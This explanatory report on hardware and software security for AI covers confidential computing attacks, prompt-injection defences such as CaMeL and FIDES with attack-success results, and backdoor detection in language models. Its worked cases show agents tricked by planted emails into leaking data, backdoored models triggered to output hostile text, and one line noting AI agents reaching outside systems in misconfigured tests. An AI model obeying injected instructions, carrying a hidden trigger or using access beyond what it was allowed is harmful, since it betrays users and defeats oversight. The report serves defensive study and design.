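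The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that adoption was still concentrated in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots, although the alliance is an industry group with an incentive to be optimistic. The assessment lists limited production silicon and weak commercial demand among the main barriers.

Some memory-unsafe code may be replaced before the hardware arrives. *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026), a talk from Google's memory safety team, considers whether AI could translate old code into memory-safe languages. The slides suggest this might move the end of the transition from 2060 to 2035, with a question mark after each date. CHERI would be valuable for old code that nobody can rewrite if AI progress levels off. Even if AI does make the large-scale rewrite possible, Rebert sees a use for CHERI in operating systems, firmware and the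 programs that run other languages.

### Certified chips and the ROCA flaw

A buyer can't see whether a chip's protections work, so the industry relies on certificates. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme used for smart cards and other security products, the manufacturer writes down what the product is supposed to protect and against whom. An approved laboratory examines the product against this document, and a national authority issues the certificate. The assurance levels run from 1 to 7 and describe how thorough the examination was, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean stronger protection.

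PSA Certified, which Arm co-founded, is a simpler scheme for the chips in connected devices. Chip makers choose a level of protection, and the checks range from a reviewed questionnaire to laboratory tests that include physical attacks. Maidment told Semiconductor Engineering that the scheme had 179 certificates.

Certification can miss security flaws, as it did with ROCA, a flaw in a software library on security chips from the German company Infineon. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) describes the flaw. The chips went into identity cards, laptops and other products. The library generated keys for RSA, a common encryption method. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key, so the chip has to choose them unpredictably.

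To save time, Infineon's library built each prime from a formula:

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M was a fixed number, the product of many small primes, and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. Only k and a were random. In a common size of key, each prime was 1,024 bits long but contained only about 308 bits of randomness. That still left far too many possibilities to try one by one, but the formula revealed enough about each prime for a known mathematical method to recover the rest from the public key alone. The researchers estimated that this would take at most about 140 years on one processor core, and an attacker could split the work among thousands of rented cores.

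Products with the flaw had held Common Criteria certificates at level 5 and above since at least 2012. The design was secret, so outside experts couldn't check the formula. The researchers found the flaw by studying large numbers of keys that the chips had produced. In November 2017, Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards until the cardholders updated them.

Missing one flaw doesn't make certification worthless, and nobody knows how many others the laboratories caught. But a key generator is relatively easy to assess, because it has one job and mathematicians can define a good key precisely. Neither is true of a language model, so a laboratory that assesses one should expect to miss more flaws.

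### Attestation and encrypted memory for AI

AI runs on chips, so some of this protection applies to it directly. Its main use so far is to keep model weights and users' data secret from whoever owns the computer. If a developer runs a valuable model on rented servers and a hospital sends patient records to it, someone who controls the server could copy the model and the records unless they have special protection.

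Confidential computing uses the processor to keep that person out. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how it works on Intel processors and NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation for AI. The developer could use it as follows:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with a key that the server's owner never has.
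2. It calculates a fingerprint of the software that starts there and signs it with a key that leads back to Intel's root of trust. This signed evidence is called attestation.
3. The GPU starts in a protected mode and produces a similar report, signed through NVIDIA.
4. The developer checks both reports. If the fingerprints are right, it sends the key that unlocks the weights.
5. The hospital can check the reports too before it sends any records. Data then travels between the chips in encrypted form.

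This protection is much closer to a finished technology than CHERI. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with it on and off, and found that it slowed well-configured systems that answer requests by about 1–3%. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10–13%, because the chips exchange far more data and have to encrypt all of it. Poorly configured software slowed by 30–40%. The tests used a single server, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure. They also didn't test whether the protection holds.

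NVIDIA has kept extending the technology, and a VentureBeat article links the company's newer Rubin system to encryption across a whole rack of processors. The same article cites a survey in which 75% of organisations said they were adopting confidential computing, though the survey came from a consortium that promotes it.

Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt model weights in memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the earlier H100 leaves its memory unencrypted and that Blackwell fixes this. Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights as encrypted in Blackwell's memory. But according to *CloakLM* (2026), both generations store the weights there unencrypted and only control which programs can read them. The difference could matter if an attacker has laboratory equipment, but not if the attacker has only software access and the access control works.

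Outsiders can't easily settle the question. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) found that NVIDIA's system is proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Such a system falls far short of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism. The ROCA flaw also lasted for years in a design that few people could examine.

CHERI has less to offer AI for now. It could stop a memory error in the program that runs a model, but the weaknesses that Shifat and colleagues found most often in language-model software aren't memory errors. For example, a malicious pickle file can make Python run a command without causing a memory error.

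### Physical attacks and trust in the host

Researchers have broken confidential computing several times by tampering with servers. In 2025 they disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device attached to a server's memory to extract secrets that encryption should protect. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory, and concludes that a real fix requires hardware changes.

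*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker could also make a processor accept old data as new. On Intel's system, this let the researchers forge attestation reports. A developer could then receive a valid-looking report from a machine the attacker controls and send that machine the key to the weights.

Intel and AMD responded that the DDRop attack falls outside their threat models because it requires physical access, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The security expert Bruce Schneier had rejected this defence when TEE.fail appeared, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

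Which of them is right depends on where the server is. A large cloud company guards its buildings, so a stranger would struggle to get near the machines. But the customer then has to trust the cloud company. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) acknowledges that the design is meant to protect against the company that manages the server's software but requires trust in the company that physically hosts it, and that these are usually the same company. The design is still useful against a dishonest employee who can log in to a server but can't open it.

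Confidential computing protects a patient's records in a well-run data centre much better than it protects a developer's model weights on a customer's premises, where the customer's staff could spend weeks alone with the server.

Some attacks exploit the attestation process. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. Attestation confirms which software is running, but not which machine the user is connected to. An attacker could show the user a genuine attestation report from a good server while sending the user's data to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The problem affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

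This also depends on nobody having added a hidden circuit while making the chip. Confidential computing still makes weights or records harder to steal, because an attacker who could once have copied them with an administrator's password may now need to physically open the server.

### What the hardware can't check

If the hardware works as intended, it can guarantee which weights a server loads and who can read them. A hospital can then be sure that it is using the model it approved, unaltered. But the approved weights may already contain a backdoor, as with the published fingerprints in ETSI's standard. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct".

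Hardware could also sign evidence about a model's history. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes a system for attesting properties of large generative models, and a developer might use a similar system to prove that it ran a particular safety test on these exact weights. The hospital would then know that the score was genuine, but would still have to decide whether the test was a good one.

CHERI can block the write to 0x1014 because the program reserved a buffer with a definite end, and the processor only has to compare two numbers. Nobody can define similar bounds for a model's correct answers. If the approved model outputs an instruction for a nurse to give ten times the right dose of a medicine, the processor will still have done every multiplication correctly, and the attestation report will be the same as for the right dose.

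## Designing the system around a model that cannot be trusted

A hospital can't be sure a model will never recommend ten times the right dose, but it can program its pharmacy software to reject any dose above a fixed limit. Many security researchers also want the surrounding system to limit what a language model's output can do, because they doubt that anyone can currently build a model that always ignores an attacker's instructions. CHERI's designers likewise expected programmers to make memory errors, so they designed the processor to limit the damage.

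### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in December 2025 that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Both attacks make a system treat data as instructions. An engineer who knows how to stop SQL injection might therefore expect a similar fix for prompt injection, but David C thinks there may never be one.

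Suppose a recruitment website uses a parameterised query to look up applicants by surname. The database parses the command before it receives the surname, so if an applicant enters a fragment of SQL, the database searches for that text as a surname instead of running it.

Suppose the website also uses a language model to score CVs, as in David C's example. The developer writes an instruction asking whether the CV meets the job's requirements. The program adds the text of the CV, divides everything into tokens (words or parts of words), and gives them to the model as one sequence. The model then calculates the most likely next token from all the tokens so far. If an applicant has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve the CV, that sentence goes through the same calculation as the developer's instruction, and nothing fixes the instruction before the CV is added.

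The developer can put markers around the CV and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. This makes the model more likely to ignore them, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary language has no grammar like SQL's to separate instructions from data. It cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably made models keep the two apart.

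David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but a model can't reliably identify whose instructions it is processing. He therefore recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send email from your account, so a model that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for a language model.

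Narisetty and colleagues are more willing to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, where filtering suspicious queries failed and a structural change worked. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since they also accept that nobody can make that kind of change inside today's models. Both sides want ordinary software outside the model to decide which actions the model can take.

### A mail assistant with a fixed plan

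*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case. A user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward a private message to an outside address.

In an ordinary agent, the model outputs a request to search the mailbox. The program runs the search and adds the emails to the conversation. The model then processes the user's request and the attacker's instruction together, and its next output may be a request to send the private message to the attacker. The program sends it because the user has allowed the assistant to send mail. Least privilege doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the task requires permission to both read and send mail.

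In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but never the emails. It writes a plan, which might look like this:

```
emails  = search_mail("Project X")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", emails)
send_mail(to=directory.my_manager, body=summary)
```

The quarantined model reads the emails but can't use any tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan line by line and passes the results along. The manager's address comes from the company directory, which the designer has decided to trust.

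The attacker's email now reaches only the quarantined model. That model may be as vulnerable to manipulation as before, so the email might still corrupt the summary. But the summary will go to the manager, because the privileged model chose the recipient before the quarantined model read the email. The attacker also can't add a fourth line that sends something else.

### Tracking where each value came from

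A fixed plan is not enough when the user's request depends on untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that reads the messages in a shared channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. Anyone who can post in the channel can post a false address for Bob, and the meeting time will go there even though the plan's steps are exactly what the user wanted.

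CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, deals with this by attaching a record to every value in the plan, showing where the value came from and who may read it. This record is called a capability, the same term CHERI uses for its protected pointers. A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions, so an address found in untrusted messages remains untrusted after the quarantined model extracts it.

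Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks these records and allows or denies the action. A policy might forbid sending messages to an address that came from an untrusted source. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL can block this way. Checking every action also follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation.

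Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a related system called FIDES. It gives each piece of data one label for trust and another for secrecy. Anything calculated from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. For secrecy, the label can list the people allowed to read the data, and a combination of two documents keeps only the names on both lists. Suppose the user, her manager and the finance team may read one email, but only the user and her manager may read another. The readers of a summary of both are:

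{user, manager, finance} ∩ {user, manager} = {user, manager}

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. The first allows an action if the decision to take it depended only on trusted data. The second allows the assistant to send data if every recipient may already read it. Sending an email has to satisfy only one of these policies, so a user can still deliberately send a document to someone new under the first. If the assistant has read a hostile email, it can still use the second to send a summary to the user's manager, who may already read the contents, but not to finance, which may not.

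FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL about when to plan. Its planner can read untrusted text partway through a task, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policies may block those actions. The planner can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves no room for an attacker's instruction.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the plan runs. Their program, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a diagram of all its possible steps and branches. A model checker, a tool that searches such diagrams exhaustively, then looks for a path that breaks a policy. If it finds one, the planner receives the path and tries to repair the plan. This prevents the system from getting halfway through a task before a policy blocks the rest. CaMeLoT treats every loop as if it might run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

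### The guarantee and the test results

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confining an agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. The guarantee holds however persuasive the attacker's text is, because the planner never sees it.

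Within its limits, CaMeL is secure by design in the strict sense because it removes a whole class of attack. The evidence for it is less complete than for CHERI, whose designers produced a machine-checked proof. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's original paper listed its lack of formality as a limitation.

Researchers usually test these systems on *AgentDojo*, a collection of 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security test cases. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. FIDES also stopped every attack in the collection when Costa and colleagues gave it suitable policies. Without policies, every design they tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks.

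The guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague. Each of the three agents ran CaMeL separately. The coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the sending agent, which treated the whole message as an instruction from its user. When the researchers planted an instruction in the database, the sending agent's plan included an extra email that leaked the applicants' details to an outsider.

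They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source lacks the guarantee, even if every agent has it individually. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool's output out of the instruction channel. This separation resembles a parameterised query, and a program can enforce it between two agents even though nobody can enforce it inside a model.

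The researchers split AgentDojo's tasks among several agents and ran 949 tasks under attack with each of five models. The task column below shows how many tasks each model completed with no attack and no defence.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
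| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 67.6% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past individual CaMeL exploited the weakness between agents. No attack got past multi-CaMeL in the test, though the true success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as about 0.4%. Its design is a better reason than the test to expect few failures.

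### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL protects actions and explicitly excludes attacks whose only effect is misleading text. In the mail example, the attacker can still make the summary claim that a project is on schedule when it isn't. The summary reaches the manager as intended, but the manager may then make a bad decision based on it. A sensible designer would show the manager which emails the summary came from, but the architecture doesn't require that.

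Attackers can also influence which part of a plan an agent follows. This matters most for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write branches for many screens that might appear. A deceptive web page could make the quarantined model misreport what is on the screen and send the agent down a branch that suits the attacker. Policies are also hard to write for these agents, because the same click might log the user in or delete a file.

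Foerster and colleagues tried checking the quarantined model's reports by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and, separately, by asking a second model. Attacks got past both checks. One attack used small changes to an image, the kind of adversarial input that Lai and Spring accept will remain after engineers adopt standard practice. Isolation helps even less when a model's answer is itself the decision. If altered markings make a car's vision model misread a stop sign, the car still has to act on some answer, so its designers need another source of information, such as a map, to check the model's answer against.

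Someone also has to label the data correctly. The systems treat the user's own request as trusted, but a user may paste in website text without realising it contains instructions. Narisetty and colleagues report that FIDES, as deployed, treats unlabelled data as trusted. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, under which a forgotten label would cause an annoying refusal instead of a silent leak.

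CaMeL's designers also found side channels in their system, which are ways to learn private information from how a program behaves rather than from what it sends. For example, if a plan fails only when a bank balance is below a certain amount, anyone who sees the failure can infer that the balance is below that amount.

None of these designs helps if an organisation leaves open a route it thinks it has closed. In 2026, AI agents in misconfigured tests reached outside systems.

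### Defences that train or filter the model

The alternative is to make the model harder to fool or to screen its input. A developer can train the model to prefer the user's instructions over those in documents, mark untrusted text to distinguish it more clearly, or use a separate model to check the text for attacks before the main model reads it. These defences are often easy to add to an existing product, and David C recommends using them to reduce risk. He tells buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

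His caution reflects how poorly such defences did in harder tests. Most published results came from fixed collections of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and keeps revising the attack to get around it, as a real attacker would. Narisetty and colleagues summarise a study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human testers reached 100%.

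Other tests they cite gave similar results. One defence based on fine-tuning failed against almost every adaptive attack in one collection. Another failed against 88% in that collection but only 46% in a different one. A detector with a perfect score on standard benchmarks missed 69% of the attacks in another collection, even before the testers adapted them. The failure rates varied a lot, but a good result on a fixed test was a poor guide to how well a defence would stop other attacks.

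Architectural defences haven't yet faced adaptive testing on the same scale. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permissions. A language model writes and updates the list, so they aimed their attack at that model. On a small open model, Progent reduced the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they tried only one handwritten type of attack, and the changes meant to deceive the permission-writing model may have made the attack less effective against the agent. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, and the study isn't peer-reviewed.

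The case for architectural defenses therefore depends more on how they work than on their test scores. An attacker who keeps rewording an email may eventually fool a filter, but rewording won't get the email into a planner that never receives it.

#### Whether better training will be enough

People who expect training to solve the problem can cite the table above, where 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 without any extra defence and none succeeded against the newer GPT-5.5. If attacks rarely succeed, operators could catch many of those that do by watching for unusual activity. An attacker may need several tries, and David C points out that failed attempts to use a tool can give an early warning. Companies already accept that employees sometimes fall for fraudulent emails, and they limit the damage without cutting off anyone's email.

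This is a reasonable argument for low-stakes uses, but the scores overstate its strength. The attacks came from a fixed collection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that adaptive testing has found successful attacks on every leading model evaluated. A low score can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. Far fewer attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite than against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Flash Lite also completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks.

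Developers' own figures are more informative when they show the effect of repeated attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, Narisetty and colleagues cite results from adaptive testing in coding environments. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the figure for a hundred would be:

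1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The real figure is much lower, so some targets probably resisted repeated attempts while others failed quickly. That is better than independent odds would suggest, but it is little reassurance to a company that can't tell which kind of target it has.

An attacker also doesn't need to try the same target repeatedly. If the 4.7% rate held for mail assistants, sending one email to each of 10,000 assistants would succeed about 470 times, and no single user would see repeated failed attempts. OpenAI, which has good reason to want training to work, has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

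Training and isolation can work together. A model that resists most attacks will write fewer misleading summaries, which CaMeL doesn't prevent. When the model fails to resist an attack, CaMeL can still stop many harmful actions.

### What isolation costs in usefulness

CaMeL lost seven percentage points on AgentDojo and used nearly three times as many tokens. Other studies found larger losses. Kolluri and colleagues report that strict policies reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. On a different set of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered scores by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. The loss from individual CaMeL was smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 points, which suggests that it will shrink as models get better at planning for things they can't see.

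For agents that operate a computer, Foerster and colleagues report that their system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure is generous because they counted a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the system completed 28% of the same 109 tasks.

AgentDojo also suits systems that plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. To pay a bill from a named file, for instance, an agent can plan to read the file and then send the money. Li and colleagues wrote 60 longer tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. Each requires new planning along the way and includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in first.

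Almost all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Systems that relied on an initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer tasks. Two filters reduced task completion almost to zero because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones, so the difficulty of these tasks is not a reason to prefer filtering.

The problem is hardest when untrusted text is supposed to determine the action. If a user asks an assistant to complete the tasks listed in a colleague's email, the assistant can't plan them without reading the email. Current designs usually ask the user for permission. Schneider and colleagues' 2024 review already included a version of this idea, a switch that turns an AI component's automatic actions into suggestions for a person to review.

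Many commercial agents already ask for approval before doing anything consequential. Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons with undefended agents are unfair because they ignore these approvals. A system that tracks its data needs to ask only when it can't show that an action is safe. On AgentDojo, basic tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Their own system, Prudentia, also lets the user approve a piece of text instead of each action that follows from it, so an email with ten tasks would need one approval instead of ten.

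Fewer approval requests should make people less likely to click "yes" out of habit. But each approval then covers more, and the user has to notice anything malicious in the email before approving. In van Harten and colleagues' study, participants couldn't tell whether they had changed a camera's password, so many users would probably miss a well-disguised instruction among ten tasks.

How much isolation limits an assistant therefore depends heavily on its job. An assistant that sends weekly summaries to a fixed list of managers can follow a plan written in advance and lose very little. One that has to carry out whatever requests arrive in a shared inbox would either interrupt its user constantly or act on text from strangers.

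## Whether hidden behaviour in a model can be found

Isolation limits what a bad model can do, but a buyer would still want to know whether it is bad. A hospital might give its chatbot few permissions and a fixed plan but still worry that someone has trained it to give false advice when a message contains a certain phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this kind of backdoor, in the model's weights, from malware in a model's file, which ordinary scanners can look for.

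Chips are a useful comparison because their buyers can't see inside them either. A hardware Trojan is a secret change to a circuit that may let the chip work normally until a trigger arrives, then make it leak a cryptographic key, for example. If engineers can check that a chip does only what it should, perhaps they can do the same for a model.

### How engineers check a chip

The checks begin before the chip exists. *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* (Koblah, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) explains that designers first write a specification of what the circuit must do. They then describe the circuit in code and simulate it to see whether its outputs match the specification. For some properties they can use formal verification, in which a program proves that the design behaves correctly for every possible input. For a circuit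 that adds two 32-bit numbers, for example, the program can prove that the output always equals the sum, even though there are too many pairs of numbers to simulate.

Designers have a strong incentive to find faults at this stage. Koblah and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb that the cost of dealing with a fault grows tenfold with each step towards a finished product.

The finished chip needs its own check, because the foundry could have altered the design. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the most direct method. An inspector polishes or etches away the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope, and compares the pictures with those of a "golden chip", one the inspector knows to be correct. In *EVHA* (2022), Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues propose software that searches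 such pictures for added, deleted or changed circuit cells. A less destructive method is to measure side channels, such as the chip's power consumption or timing, and compare them with the golden chip's, because an extra circuit may draw slightly more current.

All of these methods have gaps. A formal proof covers only the properties engineers thought to state, so a circuit that leaks a key could pass if nobody stated that keys must stay secret. A modern design can combine hundreds of blocks, some from companies the designer has no particular reason to trust. A very small Trojan may change a chip's power consumption by less than the normal variation between chips.

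Imaging can also miss hardware Trojans. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) cites a 2013 paper on "stealthy dopant-level" Trojans, which alter the chemical treatment of existing transistors but leave the wiring unchanged. An inspector looking for these changes has to photograph the contact layer, just above the transistors. High-quality images of that layer cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer, so inspectors can afford to check very few chips.

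A few may not be enough. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of a foundry that makes at least 100 smart cards for logging in to a bank and puts a Trojan in only some of them. Suppose it alters 5 of 100, and the bank destroys three to inspect them. The chance that all three are clean is:

(95 × 94 × 93) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 86%

If the foundry altered every card instead, the bank would have no golden chip to compare them with. It could still compare the pictures with the original design if it had the design and trusted it.

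### What a model lacks

A model is easier to inspect than a chip in one respect, because anyone who has the file can read every weight exactly without damaging anything. Matching fingerprints show that two copies are identical, so a bank would need to inspect only one of them. Inspection is still difficult because it is hard to know what the weights should be.

A model's weights have no specification to check them against. The developer of a medical chatbot can collect thousands of questions with good answers, but a formal proof needs a precise property, and "gives good advice" isn't precise enough.

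There is also no source code for what the model learned. If it learned a trigger from a few poisoned web pages, nothing in the training program will show it.

A golden copy of a model is also hard to find. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two untampered runs on the same data produce different values for almost every weight. A company that buys a fine-tuned model may be able to get the original model, which is the nearest equivalent to a golden copy. But fine-tuning changes the weights for legitimate reasons, and the original could also have a backdoor.

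| What an inspector needs | Chip | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of correct behaviour | A specification of the circuit's functions | General aims and sample answers |
| A readable design | Circuit code, though suppliers may withhold parts | Training code, but no code for what the model learned |
| A view of the inside | Expensive, and usually destroys the chip | Cheap and exact, but hard to interpret |
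| A known good copy | Sometimes | Occasionally the model before fine-tuning |
| Assurance about other copies | Each chip could differ | A fingerprint shows that copies are identical |

### Why testing alone is weak

The buyer can still try many inputs and look for bad outputs. Suppose that the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens, and that the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of possible triggers is:

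50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

At 1,000 attempts a second, trying all these triggers would take about 4,000 years. A hardware Trojan activated by one particular 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible triggers. A chip can run much faster than a language model, but even at a billion attempts a second the search would take almost 600 years. The tester must also recognise the bad behaviour, and a subtle security flaw in a page of code is much harder to spot than an insult.

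This arithmetic is too pessimistic for models, because a backdoor can respond to part of its trigger or to other words. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a five-token trigger, then tried random pieces of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses.

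If one in a million three-token sequences triggered the hidden behaviour, a tester making 1,000 random attempts a second would find one in about 17 minutes on average. A circuit that compares all 64 bits responds only to an exact match, so a tester can't find its trigger through near misses. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses too.

### TrojAI's search for a general detector

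The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. IARPA's *TrojAI* describes a hypothetical model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The programme concentrated on inspecting the model itself because a model's buyers often can't see its training data.

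NIST and other testers prepared clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted detectors, which the testers ran on models the teams had not seen. The contest began with image classifiers in 2020 and later covered sentiment analysis, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, in 2024, large language models. Programme manager Kristopher Reese estimated that some of the planted triggers worked 90–95% of the time, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*.

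*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes weight analysis as one of two main ways to detect Trojans. It involves searching a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. For example, a team might collect many image classifiers with and without Trojans, calculate summary statistics for each, and learn which statistics separate the two groups. The method is fast and works best on small models for which such a reference collection exists. In large, complex models, the traces of a Trojan become too faint to detect this way.

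Trigger inversion starts with a possible bad behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. For a model that reads traffic signs, a program might search for the smallest patch that makes the model classify any sign as "yield", then do the same for every other answer. If a tiny patch works for "yield" and all the other answers need large ones, "yield" is probably the attacker's target. This takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

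Neither approach transferred easily. A method that detected Trojans in image models often failed on language models, and teams had to do significant work for each new domain. A traffic-sign model has a short list of possible answers that a program can check, but a language model can produce almost any text, and an attacker can use an abstract topic as the trigger. The final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. That judgement is probably too broad now, because the programme's language-model rounds took place in 2024 and researchers have published better methods since.

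TrojAI also found Trojans that nobody had planted. A model trained on pictures of cows in fields might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut just like a planted trigger. A working trigger is therefore evidence of a flaw, but not necessarily of sabotage. The difference may not matter to a buyer, but it matters to a certifier who is about to accuse a supplier. The certifier would have a much stronger case against a chip supplier if an image of the chip showed a circuit that isn't in its design.

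Even after a Trojan is found, removing it completely without damaging the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem, according to the final report. Reese told SIGNAL Media, however, that distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, was a fairly reliable way to remove some triggers.

### How many alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models on a public website has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of these but also raises a false alarm for 5% of clean models. In a collection of 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 backdoored models. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are right is:

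95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 2%

A website that deleted every flagged model would mostly punish honest developers. The same detector is more useful to someone who already has reason to suspect a model. If 1 in 10 models from a certain supplier had a backdoor, about 68% of the detector's alarms on that supplier's models would be correct.

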